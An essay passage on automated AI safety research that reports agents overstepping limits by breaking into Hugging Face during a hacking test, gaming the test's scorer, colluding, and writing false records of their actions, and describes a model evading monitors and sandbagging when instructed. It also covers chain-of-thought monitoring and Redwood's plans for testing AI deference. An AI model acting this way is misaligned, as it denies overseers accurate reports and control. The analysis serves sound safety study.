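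People could save time by checking a random sample. If checking everything takes 10% of the cycle, checking a tenth of the results takes about 1%, and the speed-up is back near 34. A sample will reveal a bad habit, such as regularly reporting only the best test, and show roughly how common it is. It is much less likely to catch an AI that spoils one important result.

Training more people to judge the research would help too. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive model, people and AIs each do some of the research and the total counts, so human work matters less as AIs do more. In the multiplicative model, people mostly direct and judge what AIs produce, so their understanding multiplies its value. If the multiplicative model is right, the years before AIs become very capable are a good time to train safety researchers, even if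 those researchers' own results soon seem minor compared with the AIs'.

Software companies already use AIs that produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then its developers were producing 3.1 times as many changes in total as in early 2025, but the number of developers reviewing changes was only 1.5 times as high.

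| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that got a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, little more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or had no human review.

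He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. The company accepted nearly as large a share of code changes as before and later undid a slightly smaller share. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

Human review declined when output only tripled, which is worrying for a slowdown because plans for automated safety research assume much larger increases. People also tend to find faults in code when they use it, but they might not discover that a claim about superintelligence is wrong until too late. On the other hand, this company's target counted finished changes regardless of how well anyone had reviewed them. A safety project could let unchecked work wait, provided nobody judges the project by the number of results it publishes.

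Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing load can cause fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, although developers also found that AI reviewers improved quality and speed. At least one company, StrongDM, has told its agents that people must not review the code.

### What supervised agents did in 2026

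In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which brought in Greenblatt from Redwood for the investigation.

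According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, though the ones the investigators saw were crude trials and easy to spot. Agents also tried to alter the records the transcripts came from, but the investigators didn't see them succeed.

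This was an extreme case of work shaped to win a score. Automated safety research also gives agents a score to improve, so it could go wrong in the same way. The incident suggests that people shouldn't accept a good score as evidence if the agents could have influenced the scoring, or assume that one agent will report another's cheating. They also need to keep the record of an experiment out of the agents' reach, because a re-run is much less useful if nobody knows what the first run did.

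The incident doesn't show that the agents were scheming. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and most of their deception was aimed at the scoring program. They were also doing a hacking test, which may encourage this behaviour more than most research does. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators covered only one week and didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

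Nobody outside OpenAI has established what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Plan C roadmap assumes a lead of one to twelve months, so investigating one serious incident could use up much of it.

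The investigators learned from the agents' chains of thought why they had joined the attack. This may become harder. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

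These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they aren't evidence that it is inclined to deceive anyone. OpenAI considers it better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Still, the drop in flags is hard to interpret when the monitors read a chain of thought that reveals less. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitors detected half as much of it, the number of flags would also halve. OpenAI's separate tests of Astra's behaviour are therefore better evidence of improvement than the flags.

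Less readable reasoning may not matter much for research that people can re-run, because they can check the result without knowing how the AI reached it. This weakens the case for using extra hardware to keep models readable. Readable reasoning matters more for work that experts have to judge, because a chain of thought may show that an AI tried twenty analyses and reported only one. It matters most for claims nobody can test, because evidence about the AI's motives is nearly all people have to judge them by.

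Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry standard.

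### Deferring where nobody can check

If people can't check an answer, they have to decide whether to defer to the AI that gave it. Redwood Research's account of how to defer safely assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means. It also assumes they have ruled out outsiders tampering with the training data or hijacking the model later, and models behaving differently when they notice a test. It needs these assumptions because it relies on behavioural tests, which show what an AI does in a given situation, and a scheming AI would behave well until the tests were over.

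That leaves a large gap, and Redwood agrees that avoiding scheming is much of the difficulty. Greenblatt and Larsen mainly hope to study models that researchers have deliberately made to scheme or misbehave in similar ways, and to find methods that also work on real schemers. Nobody can be sure those methods will carry over. The decline in monitorability makes the gap harder to close, since reading a model's chain of thought would be one of the more direct ways to notice scheming.

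Even if developers close it, they still have to show that the AI is good at work they can't check and that it makes a real effort. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to fix problems that show up quickly in ordinary use, but not problems that appear only in long, open-ended research. An AI might do the equivalent of 30 years of conceptual work and make much less progress than people would have in that time, even though each page could look reasonable.

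Redwood suggests several kinds of behavioural test. Developers could remove key results in a well-understood field, such as string theory, from an AI's training data, then see whether it makes progress from an early, confused stage of the subject. They could also give it smaller pieces of real safety work, set it exams on narrow conceptual problems, or tempt it with an easy chance to cheat. Tests in other fields give the clearest results, but they take a lot of effort to set up and reveal less about whether the AI would make good strategic decisions.

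To learn how an AI might behave on tasks too hard to check, developers could deliberately supervise it less well than they could. For example, they could train several versions of a model with progressively weaker supervision, then examine each with the best supervision they have. If the weakly supervised versions behave almost as well as the others, good behaviour may extend some way beyond what people can check. If behaviour gets steadily worse as supervision weakens, developers should expect trouble on harder tasks. Redwood Research would like to plot behaviour against supervision quality as a curve but doubts that the measurements will be tidy enough.

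Long projects are easier to test than they sound, because AIs work so quickly. Suppose the AIs will work for five months after the handoff, at 50 times human speed. In a one-month trial, they would do about four years' worth of human work, and the real project would be only five times as long. But people may need years to judge what the trial produced. In some fields, they can't judge it reliably however hard they try, and an AI trained on their judgements may learn to imitate their mistakes.

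Developers will also want to improve the AI each time it fails a test, and after enough rounds it may be good at the tests and little else. Redwood recommends holding back some very different tests and preferring methods that researchers have an independent reason to expect to work. A failure on the held-back tests would show that the improvements hadn't carried over, but developers would still have to find improvements that did.

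One objection is that human safety researchers disagree about almost everything important, so nobody knows what good judgement would look like. Redwood Research replies that thoughtful people with very different views, including Kokotajlo and MIRI's Soares, probably all have good enough judgement for this work. Worse judgement might make the work several times slower without ruining it, and human researchers would face the same disagreements doing the work themselves. This is a fair answer for research, where people can often correct mistakes. It is less convincing for decisions such as when to build a more capable successor, because one bad choice could be irreversible.

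Redwood hopes that each generation of AIs will improve on the last, but this depends on the first ones starting within what it calls a "basin of good deference". If such a basin exists, it also answers the objection that the plan is circular, since people would only have to get the first AIs into it. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is not confident about how hard it is to reach. Developers also can't watch several generations of AIs improve each other before deciding whether to rely on the basin.

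People can defer to AIs on some tasks before others. They might let AIs choose which experiments to run but keep decisions about strategy for themselves, and widen the AIs' role as evidence builds. Redwood expects partial deference to matter well before a full handoff. It lets people start with tasks where they could survive the AIs' mistakes, although research still has to wait for slow human decisions.

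All this testing depends heavily on human judgement, which AIs can't speed up much until people trust them. Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months, and much easier with a few years. In a rush, Redwood would defer to AIs once its best guess was that doing so beat the alternatives, though it warns that deferring then could still be extremely risky. If a ten-year agreement held, the alternatives would include another year of testing, so people could insist on much better evidence before deferring.
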